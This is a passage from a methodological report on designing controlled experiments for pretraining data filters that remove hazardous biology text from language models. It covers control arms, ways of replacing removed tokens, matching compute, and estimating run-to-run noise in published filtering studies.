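Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. An experimenter can study the overlap between a target subject and a harmless neighboring one by deliberately removing the neighbor too. Shilov and colleagues did this with 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. Their target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Their weak filter removed only biology articles, while their strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They trained all models for the same number of steps and averaged the results over three runs.

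The strict filter left the model with less knowledge of biology, so the other filtered model must have learned some biology from the neighboring articles. The strict filter also did more damage to knowledge of the neighboring subjects. Its benefit was that the model needed 350 steps of further training, instead of 325, to catch up with the unfiltered model on biology. Both filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general subjects such as history and culture, because they spent more of their fixed number of training steps on those subjects.

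The strict filter changed more than one thing, because the extra articles it removed included biology that Wikipedia's labels had missed as well as harmless chemistry. A cleaner comparison would keep the target documents and remove only the harmless ones that resemble them. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, roughly nine in ten of the web documents that the blocklist removed were probably off target. A model trained without those documents, but with the hazardous ones, would show how much of the fall in WMDP-Bio scores came from losing background biology. If most of the fall came from that loss, a more precise filter would preserve more harmless biology but also block less of the target knowledge. This comparison requires another full training run, so it is worth adding mainly when a filter has clearly damaged neighboring subjects.

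### Filtering only one stage

A developer may also want to know whether it has to filter both pretraining and annealing. Four models answer this in a two-by-two design, here with invented scores on the target subject:

| Invented scores, % correct | Annealing unfiltered | Annealing filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining unfiltered | 60 | 52 |
| Pretraining filtered | 55 | 42 |

Filtering only pretraining lowers the score by 5 points, filtering only annealing lowers it by 8, and filtering both lowers it by 18, which is 5 more than the two separate drops combined. Statisticians call the extra 5 points an interaction. Here it would mean that the model can partly learn in one stage what the filter removed from the other, so testing only one-stage filters would underestimate the effect of filtering both. The calculation is unreliable near chance, where scores can't fall further.

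Since two arms can share each pretraining run, this design needs little more training than a plain filtered and unfiltered pair. At O'Brien and colleagues' token counts, it takes 1.2 trillion tokens instead of 1.1 trillion. None of their finished models had a filter in only one stage, but another group with suitable annealing data could train the two missing models from the released end-of-pretraining models, using 100 billion tokens in total.

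Data added late in training can have an outsized effect. Tice and colleagues found that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI only in midtraining changed the base model's answers more than spreading about ten times as many over all of training. That result concerns behavior, so it may not hold for factual knowledge.

Stage comparisons also often mix up timing and amount. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals at different points in the training of 1.7-billion-parameter models. With ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those that started getting this material after 20% or 60% of training. But a later start meant less of the material, so either could explain the result. Glarou and Jaggi handled this better in their timing test by packing their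 special training steps closer together when they started later, which kept the total number the same. A one-stage filter has the same problem, since filtering pretraining usually removes far more tokens than filtering annealing. The experimenter should report how many tokens each arm lost alongside its score.

### Minimum sets of arms

The recommendations below assume one run per arm and a pretraining stage ten times as long as annealing. A "full run" includes both stages. The last column is based on Tice and colleagues' figure of about 20,000 H100 hours for each 6.9-billion-parameter run.

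| Budget | Arms | Full runs | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Two-by-two: no filter, pretraining only, annealing only, both | 2.2 | 44,000 |
| Medium | The small set, plus random removal matched by source and length, plus a more lenient filter | 4.2 | 84,000 |
| Large | The medium set, plus two more filter strengths, plus plain random removal, plus removal of harmless lookalikes only | 8.2 | 164,000 |

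The small set leaves out random removal because a developer deciding whether to adopt a filter mainly needs to know its total effect. The effect of losing text should also be small when the filter removes only a few percent of the corpus and the developer can replace what was removed with similar text. If the recipe has no annealing stage, the small set is just the basic pair, and random removal is the first arm to add.

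With a medium budget, the experimenter can tell how much of the effect comes from the content and roughly whether a gentler filter would be enough. The large set gives a curve with five points, counting the unfiltered model. Comparing its two random-removal arms shows what the model loses when scientific and other specialist text is removed, hazardous or not. The lookalike arm shows how much of the remaining effect comes from removing harmless documents on neighboring subjects.

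## Replacing the removed tokens

Filtering removes text from the training data, and a model trained only on what remains may score lower on every subject because it had less training. O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. both replaced what they removed with other text to keep the amount of training equal, but they used different methods. Every method of replacement changes something besides the hazardous content.

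### Training on less text

An experimenter can also choose not to replace the removed tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. If those documents held 8.42% of the tokens, about 458 billion of the 500 billion tokens remained. A model trained for one pass over the remaining tokens would have repeated no text and seen only text that the unfiltered model also saw. But it would have had 8.42% fewer training steps and used that much less compute.

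The fair comparison for such a model is an unfiltered one that also trains on 458 billion tokens, which amounts to the random-removal control. A copy of the full-length unfiltered model saved at 458 billion tokens is a rougher substitute. Training programs usually lower the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) toward the end of a run, and the loss tends to drop as they do. The saved copy would have missed the end of that drop. This hardly matters when the gap in training tokens is 8%, but it could matter a lot when the gap is 50%.

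Not replacing the removed tokens makes sense if the developer has no other text to use, because the experiment then measures the result the developer would get. Otherwise, it makes the filter look more harmful to performance than it needs to be.

### Repeating the remaining text

The experimenter can keep the number of tokens equal by going through the remaining text more than once. If the filter removes a share r of the tokens, then

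passes over the remaining text = 1 / (1 − r)

With r = 0.0842, this gives 1.09 passes, so the model sees about 42 billion tokens twice. O'Brien and colleagues used this method and describe it as "slightly more than one epoch", where an epoch is one full pass.

The true figure may be higher, because they report the share of documents removed, not the share of tokens. A long scientific paper is more likely than a short web page to contain the two listed terms needed to trigger their blocklist. If the removed documents were twice as long as the average, they held 16.8% of the tokens and the model made 1.20 passes over the rest. In the annealing data, the share of tokens removed may instead be lower than the share of documents, because most of the removed documents came from a collection of scientific papers whose entries average only about 370 tokens, against about 560 for the whole annealing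 mix.

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training a model on the same text for up to about four passes does negligible harm. Further passes kept giving useful gains until about the sixteenth, and the gains ended at about the 40th, according to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). Muennighoff and colleagues described this pattern with a quantity called effective data, which replaces the number of training tokens in the usual formula for predicting loss (*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, 2026). Each further pass adds less to effective data, which can never exceed a fixed ceiling.

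To study when repeated text can compete with new text, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeated high-quality text until it matched a loosely filtered dataset in size. According to Mohri and colleagues, the repeated text could give the better model at low compute, but the outcome at high compute remained speculative. Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for better training methods for developers with plenty of compute and little data. Mohri and colleagues followed both groups in tuning weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters toward zero, to get more out of repeated text. So if a strict filter forces many passes over the remaining text, training both models with identical settings may put the filtered one at a disadvantage.

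The most detailed measurements come from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes and compared each with models of the same size that had seen only fresh text. For every repeated run, they worked out how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss. The value of a repeated token is then

η = (equivalent fresh tokens − unique tokens) / (total tokens − unique tokens)

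If a model makes two passes over 10 billion tokens and matches a model trained on 19 billion new tokens, the second pass is equivalent to 9 billion new tokens, so η is 0.9. If repeated text were as good as new text, η would be 1.

Chai and Xiong found that a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, regardless of model size or length of training. The value then fell with further passes, fastest in models with little data for their size. In eight-pass runs, the average repeated token was worth zero or less at 5 training tokens per parameter and about 0.65 of a fresh token at 300.

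If these values hold for the 6.86-billion-parameter models, the 42 billion repeated tokens did the work of at least 37 billion fresh ones. The loss is equivalent to at most 5.5 billion tokens, or about 1% of pretraining. Chai and Xiong also fitted a formula for how much repetition raises the loss compared with fresh text:

increase in loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

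They measure loss in bits per byte of text, which allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently. For 1.09 passes over 458 billion tokens, the formula gives an increase in loss of about 0.00002 bits per byte, less than a hundredth of the smallest difference they treat as measurable. This estimate extrapolates to a model 19 times larger than any used to fit the formula, and to less repetition, because the fitted runs made at least two full passes. Still, it would have to be hundreds of times too low for repetition to explain much of the filtered models' results.

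Repetition becomes a serious problem only for much stricter filters. A filter has to remove half of the corpus to force two passes and three quarters to force four. Chai and Xiong estimate that the average repeated token falls to half the value of a fresh one after about 2.7 × (total tokens / parameters)^0.24 passes. For O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining, that is between seven and eight passes, so a filter would have to remove about 87% of the text to reach that point. Quality filters do remove that much. The strictest that Mohri and colleagues tested kept 2.1% of the raw text, so its model had to repeat its text almost 50 times as often as the unfiltered model to get the same amount of training.

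At that extreme, repeating text can be worse than not replacing the removed tokens at all. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check had a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. The theory of effective data can't describe this, because it never gives a repeated token a value below zero.

The arrangement of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong found that repeating one slice of the data several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the same repeats out. Concentrating repeats on a few documents was also harmful. The experimenter should therefore choose the repeated documents at random from the remaining data and scatter the repeats through the run.

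With a fixed amount of unique text, the best number of passes over it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The best number barely changed when the unique text grew in proportion to the model. If an experimenter trains several model sizes on the same filtered corpus, the filter could therefore seem more harmful in larger models only because repeating text harms their training sooner.

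Repeating the corpus also repeats the hazardous documents that the filter missed. With two passes, the model trains on each of these documents twice, and so has a better chance of learning it. Loss on ordinary text doesn't show how large this effect is.

### Drawing new text from a larger pool

Chen and colleagues avoided repetition by building their filtered dataset from a larger pool. To do the same, O'Brien and colleagues would have had to start with about 546 billion pretraining tokens to have 500 billion left after filtering. The filter has to cover the extra text too, or the replacements will reintroduce hazardous documents.

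This method keeps the length of training equal and shows the model every document once. But Chen and colleagues matched the number of examples, which may not match the number of tokens. Suppose a filter removes 5% of the documents, each twice as long as an ordinary one, and the experimenter replaces them with as many ordinary ones. The filtered dataset then has 4.8% fewer tokens. This problem doesn't arise if an "example" is a block of fixed length, as in many training programs, and matching the number of tokens avoids it in either case.

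New text also changes the balance of subjects, because a random draw from the web contains little biology. The filtered model sees less biology than the unfiltered one and slightly more of everything else. This is a real drawback of filtering if the developer would replace the removed text the same way in its own product, but it is misleading if the developer would look for more biology text instead.

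The two models will also differ by chance, because one has seen some documents that the other has not. The experimenter can limit these chance differences by keeping all shared documents in the same order and putting each replacement where a removed document of similar length was.

Researchers running a small experiment can nearly always find more text to replace what a filter removes, but a frontier developer may not be able to. The standard version of DCLM has about 3.8 trillion tokens, according to Mohri and colleagues. If a developer with Grok 4's compute scaled model and data equally, the run would use 80 trillion tokens, or 21 passes over DCLM. Large developers have other sources, but good scientific text is scarce, and a biology filter removes a lot of it. If the researchers replace the removed papers with new ones and the frontier developer can't, the experiment will underestimate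 the filter's collateral damage at the frontier.

### Adding harmless text from the neighboring subject

The experimenter can instead replace the removed text with similar text. O'Brien and colleagues did this in annealing for their Weak Filter model. The classifier rejected 4.96% of the annealing documents and approved another 4.40% that the blocklist had flagged. They replaced the rejected documents with approved ones to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

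This share would otherwise have dropped noticeably. The blocklist flagged about 8.3 million annealing documents, and the collection of scientific papers has 31 million entries. If all the flagged documents had come from that collection, removing them would have cut it by more than a quarter.

If the team took the replacements from the annealing mix itself, each approved document appeared about 2.1 times on average. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave each model a fixed number of training tokens, repeated text on one specialist subject up to seven times, and filled the rest with web text that appeared once. Loss on held-out mathematics was lowest with about five repetitions. The best number was lower for Wikipedia, code and medical text, and medical text is the closest of these to biology. Two repetitions may therefore be harmless or even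 helpful, but five could be too many.

An experimenter can first look for the best number on a small model. Li and colleagues found that the best number rose slightly with model size when training tokens per parameter stayed the same, so the small model's result should be a cautious choice for a larger one. The best number hardly depended on how much unique text they had.

Adding neighboring text makes the effect of filtering harder to isolate, because the model both loses the target documents and trains more on related harmless ones. The extra training may hide some of the filter's collateral damage, because a model can get worse at one part of biology and better at another that the test happens to cover. It may also raise the target score, as even false biology documents often did in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

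This makes the two main filtered models hard to compare. They differ only in their annealing data. The Strong Filter model's data excluded every flagged document and repeated some of the rest, while the Weak Filter model's data kept the flagged documents that were approved and included more of them. The Weak Filter model scored 1.6 percentage points higher on MMLU and 2.3 points higher on the cloze version of WMDP-Bio. Either difference could come from the more lenient filter, the replacement text or chance.

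O'Brien later called the choice of replacement text a "subtle but important hyperparameter", a setting chosen before training. He added that extra general biology text had offset most of the loss of harmless knowledge. This is plausible and fits the MMLU scores. But no two of the study's six models differ only in their replacement text, so we can't tell from the published scores how much of the benefit came from that text.

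One more annealing run would help settle this. It would start from the same pretrained model as the Weak Filter model and use the same filter, but replace the removed tokens with repeats from the whole remaining mix. The difference between the two models' scores would be the effect of the extra biology. Another run would skip the filter and give the model the same extra biology in place of ordinary web text. If its target score rose, the replacement text was offsetting the filter's effect. Each run takes only 50 billion tokens.

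### Masking tokens inside documents

An experimenter can filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford's document filter for medical text removed 18% of documents, but by their token labels, only half of the removed text was medical. The filter also missed some medical text, because about 77% of documents had at least one medical token and many had only a few.

The researchers tried two ways of filtering tokens. In loss masking, the model processes the whole document, but the training program ignores its errors on the medical tokens. The model gets no practice at predicting those tokens, but it still sees them and can use them to predict the harmless words that follow, so it may learn something about what they mean. In token removal, the program also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the medical words but has to learn from sentences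 with missing words.

Neither method leaves the usual gap, because the document keeps its length. But "the same number of tokens" can now mean either the tokens a model processes or the tokens it learns to predict. If a model processes 100 billion tokens and 20% of them are masked, it learns to predict only 80 billion. To learn to predict 100 billion, it would have to process 125 billion, which takes 25% more compute because a masked token takes about as much compute to process as any other.

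Which count to match depends on the question. Matching the tokens read keeps compute equal and shows what a developer with a fixed budget would get. Matching the tokens learned from shows how well the method preserves harmless knowledge for the same amount of training signal. The choice is especially important when comparing masking with a document filter. If the experimenter replaces the removed documents, the document-filtered model learns from all 100 billion tokens, 25% more than the masked model. If the experimenter doesn't replace them, the document-filtered model may learn from fewer tokens than the masked one. Rathi and Radford do not specify whether masked tokens count toward their training budget or whether they replaced removed documents.

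Masking can also change the size of each training step. Training programs average the error over a batch of tokens. If the program divides by all the tokens, masking 20% of them shrinks the total error signal. If it divides only by the unmasked tokens, each of those counts for 25% more. Either method is reasonable, but all the masked arms should use the same one. A control that masks the same number of randomly chosen tokens, in stretches of similar length, would show how much of the damage comes from masking itself.

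Masking entire hazardous documents and leaving them in place lets the filtered and unfiltered models process the same batches in the same order. This removes one source of chance variation, which can be useful in some experiments. However, the filtered model still processes the hazardous text during training, so the test no longer matches a filter that deletes it.

### Choosing and reporting a replacement

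| Method | What stays equal | What changes besides the target text | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on less text | One pass; no new documents | Fewer tokens and steps, less compute | The developer has no other text |
| Repeat the remaining text | Tokens read, compute | Some text appears more than once, including hazardous text the filter missed | The filter removes less than about half of the corpus |
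| Draw new text from a larger pool | Tokens read, compute, one pass | Different documents; less text on neighboring subjects | The developer has spare text of similar quality |
| Add neighboring harmless text | Tokens read, compute, rough share of the neighboring subject | Extra practice on related material, often with repeats | The developer plans to do the same in its product |
| Mask the loss on target tokens | Tokens read, compute, order of documents | Fewer tokens to learn from; target text stays visible | The target text is scattered through harmless documents |
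| Replace target tokens with placeholders | Tokens read, compute, order of documents | Fewer tokens to learn from; broken sentences | The same, when the model must not see the target text |

The best replacement method is usually the one the developer would use in its real training run. When an experiment compares several filters, every filtered arm should use the same replacement method, or the comparison will mix the effects of the filters with the effects of the replacement data.

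Whatever the method, a report on the experiment should contain enough detail for another team to rebuild each arm's token budget. For every arm and every stage of training, that means giving:

- the number of tokens the filter removed from each source, as well as the number of documents
- where the replacement text came from, and whether it went through the same filter
- how many passes the model made over each source, including the replacement text
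- how many tokens the model read and how many it learned from

By this rule, O'Brien and colleagues would need to report how many tokens they removed in pretraining, which would settle whether their blocklist model made 1.09 or 1.20 passes. They would also need to report how many times each approved document appeared in annealing for the Weak Filter model.

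## Holding compute equal and running enough seeds

Two models that process the same number of tokens can still get different amounts of training, and two runs of the same arm end with slightly different scores. An experimenter has to rule out both explanations before attributing a difference in scores to the filter.

### What to keep the same

The table lists the settings that should match and the values O'Brien and colleagues used. The batch size is the number of tokens the model processes for each update to its parameters.

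| Setting | Value in every arm |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.86 billion |
| Tokens | 500 billion in pretraining, 50 billion in annealing |
| Batch size | about 4.2 million tokens |
| Adjustments (steps) | 119,209 in pretraining, 11,921 in annealing |
| Learning rate | rises to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 1% of steps, then falls to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ in pretraining and to zero in annealing |
| Starting weights | the same random numbers |
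| Data order | matched only in part |

Data order is hard to match because training software joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of fixed length, here 2,048 tokens. Removing one document shifts the later cuts, so the filtered model trains on the same sentences grouped differently. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) note in *PolyPythias* that GPT-NeoX, the training software both they and O'Brien and colleagues used, shuffles documents before packing them into sequences. A new shuffle therefore changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order.

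### Why a run stopped early is not a match

O'Brien and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, a common choice. After the short warm-up, the rate at step t of a run planned for T steps is roughly

rate = low + ½ × (high − low) × (1 + cos(πt / T))

The planned length T affects the learning rate at every step. With the pretraining values above, the rate halfway through is 1.56 × 10⁻⁴, or 13 times the final rate, so a checkpoint saved then is a poor match for a run planned for 250 billion tokens. By 458 billion tokens, the length of a single pass after blocklist filtering, the rate has fallen to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, close to its final value.

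Extending a finished run doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025), a model that resumes training after its cosine schedule has ended does worse than one whose schedule covered the full run from the start. If two arms must differ in length, each needs a schedule set to its own length.

A different schedule reduces the compute needed to compare arms at several lengths. The experimenter keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run, then lowers it quickly in a cooldown. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), this matched a well-tuned cosine schedule, and a cooldown of 10,000 steps was enough in a run of 200,000. The experimenter can save copies of each arm along the way and give each copy its own cooldown. If the cooldown takes the last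 tenth of training, producing finished models at 100, 250 and 500 billion tokens requires training on 535 billion tokens per arm, compared with 850 billion for three separate runs. A small drawback is that the best constant rate may depend on the intended length, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out.

### When to charge for the filter

A filter takes compute that the unfiltered arm doesn't need. O'Brien and colleagues estimate 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for building their two-stage filter and running it on all the data, and 3.14 × 10²² for one training run. The filter therefore adds

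(2.62 × 10²⁰) / (3.14 × 10²²) = 0.83%

The reported training compute is higher than the 2.3 × 10²² given by the 6 × N × D rule, mainly because the training software recalculated some intermediate results to save memory. The filter adds 1.2% to the rule's figure.

An experimenter who wants to know how removing the text changed the model should ignore the compute used for filtering and train both arms on the same number of tokens. If the question is what a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute, the experimenter should count the filtering, for example by giving the unfiltered model extra training that uses the same compute. Here that would be 4.6 billion tokens on top of 550 billion, which is too little to matter.

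Filtering compute would matter for a more demanding filter. A classifier with n parameters needs about 2n operations per token, because it only makes predictions. Running it once over the whole corpus increases training compute by a fraction n / (3N), where N is the number of parameters in the model being trained. A classifier a tenth the size of the model adds 3.3%, and one as large as the model adds a third.

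About 70% of O'Brien and colleagues' filtering compute went into building the filter, mostly to have Llama models label and rewrite documents. Training a 410-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a ninth of what it took to build the filter. Counting all of that compute against such a small run would be misleading, since a developer would build the filter once and use it for a much larger model.

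Other safeguards also require extra compute. Glarou and Jaggi's method adds one training step for every 50 ordinary ones, or 2% more steps. They don't account for this compute when comparing how well each method preserves other knowledge, and leave that to future work.

### Tuning once or for each arm

Identical settings can still favor one arm if they suit its data better. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that even slight changes to the learning rate can make small-model comparisons of datasets inconsistent. The researchers recommend very low learning rates for such tests, and they think developers should tune the data and the settings together in the long term.

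Tuning once is probably enough for a hazard filter that removes less than a tenth of the corpus, because the filtered and unfiltered datasets are almost the same. The experimenter can tune on unfiltered data, use the result for every arm, and check it by training pairs of small models at half and at twice the chosen learning rate. If the filter's effect stays about the same, separate tuning isn't worth the compute.

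Separate tuning makes more sense when a strict filter forces many passes over the remaining text, or when masking leaves one arm with fewer tokens to learn from. Every arm should then get the same number of trials. If an experimenter tries five equally good settings once each, luck alone will put the best score about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. (The standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average.) An arm with one trial gets no such boost. Retraining each arm with its chosen setting and a new seed (the number that determines a run's random choices) gives a score without this bias.

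### Where the noise comes from

Part of the noise comes from the starting weights and the data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured both with 300-million-parameter models, training five for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Either one alone produced nearly as much variation as both together, probably because any small early difference grows during training. Two independent sources of noise of those sizes would have produced a combined standard deviation of 0.0105.

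Giving both arms the same starting weights may remove little noise, since the filter changes the data anyway. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also found that benchmark scores varied substantially among 1.3-billion-parameter models that had the same data order and differed only in their starting weights, which suggests that fixing one source of noise is not enough.

Matching seeds sometimes makes the measured effect less noisy. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three seeds to test a preliminary training stage on artificial text. Without that stage, the models averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a group of benchmarks. Adding it raised these averages by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, gains with a standard deviation of about 0.12. If the runs in each pair had been unrelated but the scores equally spread, that standard deviation would have been about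 0.31. Three pairs are weak evidence, but matching takes no extra compute, so an experimenter should use the same list of seeds in every arm and calculate the filter's effect separately for each seed.

The choice of test questions is another source of noise, because a different set of questions on the same subject would give a different score. For a model that answers a share p of q questions correctly, the standard error from this source is

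√(p × (1 − p) / q)

A standard error is the standard deviation we would expect in an estimate if we repeated the measurement. O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio has 868 questions, so the unfiltered model's score of 43% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Training more models does not reduce this error, because they all answer the same questions. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered models question by question usually does, because a hard question tends to be hard for both.

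In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that adding questions to some benchmarks brought diminishing returns after about a thousand. Scores on their automatically generated test of about 30,000 questions fluctuated more during training than scores on 300 questions from an established science test.

Fine-tuning after pretraining adds noise of its own. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the error from the choice of questions. Suppose an arm has n pretrained models and the experimenter fine-tunes each of them m times. The standard error of the arm's average is then

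√(A² / n + B² / (n × m))

where A is the standard deviation due to pretraining and B the standard deviation due to fine-tuning. More fine-tuning runs shrink only the second term. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two pretrained models fine-tuned once each gave a smaller standard error (2.43 points) than one pretrained model fine-tuned four times (2.93).

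A weakness of the published experiments on how quickly filtered models relearn a subject is that their error bars leave out the variation a new pretraining run would add. Glarou and Jaggi average their main results over three fine-tuning seeds but pretrained each model with only one seed. O'Brien and colleagues' error bars for further training on the target papers cover four fine-tuning runs of each pretrained model.

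### How many runs a comparison needs

If each arm has n independent runs and scores within an arm have standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

SE = s × √(2 / n)

For runs with matched seeds, the experimenter can instead take the standard deviation of the n differences and divide it by √n.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way when there are many runs. With few runs it has to extend further, because they give only a rough estimate of s. This table assumes s is 1 percentage point.

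| Runs per arm | Standard error of the difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | ±4.3 |
| 3 | 0.82 | ±2.3 |
| 5 | 0.63 | ±1.5 |
| 10 | 0.45 | ±0.9 |

With one run per arm, the experiment gives no estimate of s at all.

To plan an experiment, choose the smallest true difference δ that would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

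n = 16 × (s / δ)² + 1

runs. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the cutoff for 5% significance and 0.84 is the extra margin for an 80% chance. The added 1 is a correction for small samples. If s is 1 point, a 2-point difference takes 5 runs per arm, a 1-point difference takes 17 and a half-point difference takes about 64.

*ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web pages by training five 400-million-parameter models on the output of each. The average scores on a combined benchmark were 0.1539 and 0.1416, with standard deviations of 0.0039 and 0.0036. The gap is more than three standard deviations, so three runs per arm would probably have been enough to detect it. For a gap a quarter as large, the formula gives 24 runs per arm.

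These numbers make a filter's side effects much harder to measure than its intended effect. A developer hopes to see target knowledge fall by perhaps ten points, which a few runs can confirm. General ability should fall by a point or less, and almost nobody has the compute for enough runs to measure that on a noisy test. When a study with three runs per arm finds "no significant drop" in general ability, the true drop could easily be 2 points, so the confidence interval is more informative than the significance result.

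### How much real runs vary

Van der Wal and colleagues trained ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, changing only the seed. Accuracy was generally consistent within each size. But two of the ten models at the largest size were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training. If one run in five goes wrong like this, a comparison between two single runs has a 36% chance of including at least one bad run. Ten models are too few to establish the rate, but spikes are easy to see in the loss curve. The experimenter should decide before training whether to repeat a run that spikes.

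In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets with three seeds each. They found that at a billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs can reach 2 percentage points on most tests for some datasets. At smaller sizes, they stopped the second and third runs after 25% of the compute budget, so those runs can't be compared fairly with the finished models.

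| Study | Parameters | Runs per condition | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | 5 | 0.008 in loss |
| *ReScraper* | 400 million | 5 | 2.5% of a combined benchmark score |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 1 billion | 3 | up to 2 points on single tests |
| *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* | 1.34 billion | 3 | 0.4 to 0.6 points on an average of several tests |
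| *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* | 3.33 billion | 3 | 0.03 to 0.09 points on the same average |

The last two rows, for models trained on randomly chosen text, don't reliably show that noise shrinks as models grow. When a standard deviation is estimated from three runs, the true value could be half as large or six times as large. Averages over several tests also vary less than single tests do.

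When the researchers in the same study kept the training seed fixed and drew different random selections of text, the results had a standard deviation of up to 0.56 points. This noise affects random-removal controls, so an experimenter who repeats one should draw a new random set of documents to remove each time.

There is little public evidence about variation at the model size O'Brien and colleagues used. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a 2024 project in which Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, but the checkpoints are not public.

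Researchers can save compute by measuring how much a score fluctuates near the end of a single run instead of training with several seeds. Heineman and colleagues trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between these models also fluctuated more over the final saved copies of one model (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Fluctuation within a run can therefore show which benchmarks are noisy, but it may not be as large as the variation between models. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the fluctuation within a run was 0.3% of the score on HellaSwag, 0.9% on a set of medical exam questions and 2.3% on MMLU.

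Averaging the scores of the last few copies removes some of this fluctuation without any extra training. It doesn't remove the differences between seeds.

### Two published differences

The 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues found at Anthropic comes from WMDP scores of 33.7 ± 0.4% and 30.8 ± 0.4%. If ± means one standard error, the 2.9-point fall has a standard error of 0.57. With the relative score r = 0.67 and the unfiltered model's 8.7-point margin over chance, the standard error of the reduction is approximately

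√(0.4² + r² × 0.4²) / 8.7 = 0.055

or 5.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for the 33% reduction therefore runs from about 22% to 44%.

But Chen and colleagues do not define ±, and they mention neither seeds nor repeated runs. The ± figure can't be the ordinary error from the choice of questions, because an error of 0.4 points at 33.7% accuracy would take about 14,000 questions, and the whole public WMDP test has fewer than 4,000. It might reflect repeated testing with different prompts, or several saved copies of each model.

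The result is much less certain than it appears if its error estimate leaves out variation between pretraining runs. If that variation adds a standard deviation of 1 point to each model's score, the standard error of the relative reduction rises to 15 percentage points, and the interval widens to about 4% to 63%. The models trained at other filter thresholds provide some further evidence, since each is a separate training run. They would be less help if Chen and colleagues compared them all with the same unfiltered model, because an unusual score for that model would distort every comparison.

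O'Brien and colleagues' largest apparent gain is on LAMBADA, the last-word test, where the Weak Filter model scored 54.05% and the unfiltered model 47.08%. The test has about 5,000 passages, so the standard error of the difference from the choice of passages is only about 1 point. The two models almost certainly differ on such passages. But each model was trained only once, so we can't tell whether the filter caused the difference.

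If scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, as they do for some billion-parameter models, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 2.8 points. The 7-point LAMBADA gain would then be about 2.5 standard errors, enough to pass the 5% significance level if it were the only comparison. But five filter combinations and four general tests make 20 comparisons, so we should expect about one to pass by chance. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, and the LAMBADA gain would not pass at that stricter level.

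Other results in the paper also suggest that the gain is fragile. In a table for a different experiment, the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score is 51.87% instead of 47.08%, while the filtered model's is almost unchanged at 54.10%, which cuts the gain to 2.2 points. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. After brief additional training on multiple-choice documents, the two models scored 61.58% and 61.73%. Such brief training would be unlikely to repair a real loss of ability, so the gap probably came from something superficial that the training changed.

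Even without repeated runs, we can roughly estimate the noise by treating the five filtered models as repeats of a single "filtered" condition. If we compare their average with the unfiltered model, the standard error of the difference is s × √(1 + 1/5), where s is the standard deviation among the five.

| Test | Unfiltered | Average of five filtered models | Difference | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error |
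|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.9 | −7.1 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3 | 26.3 | −10.0 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 49.8 | +2.7 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

With only five filtered models, an effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant. Both drops in target knowledge meet that threshold, but the LAMBADA gain is far below it. The check is rough because real differences between the filters inflate the standard error, while shared starting weights and probably some shared pretraining runs make it too small.

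### Splitting a budget between seeds and size

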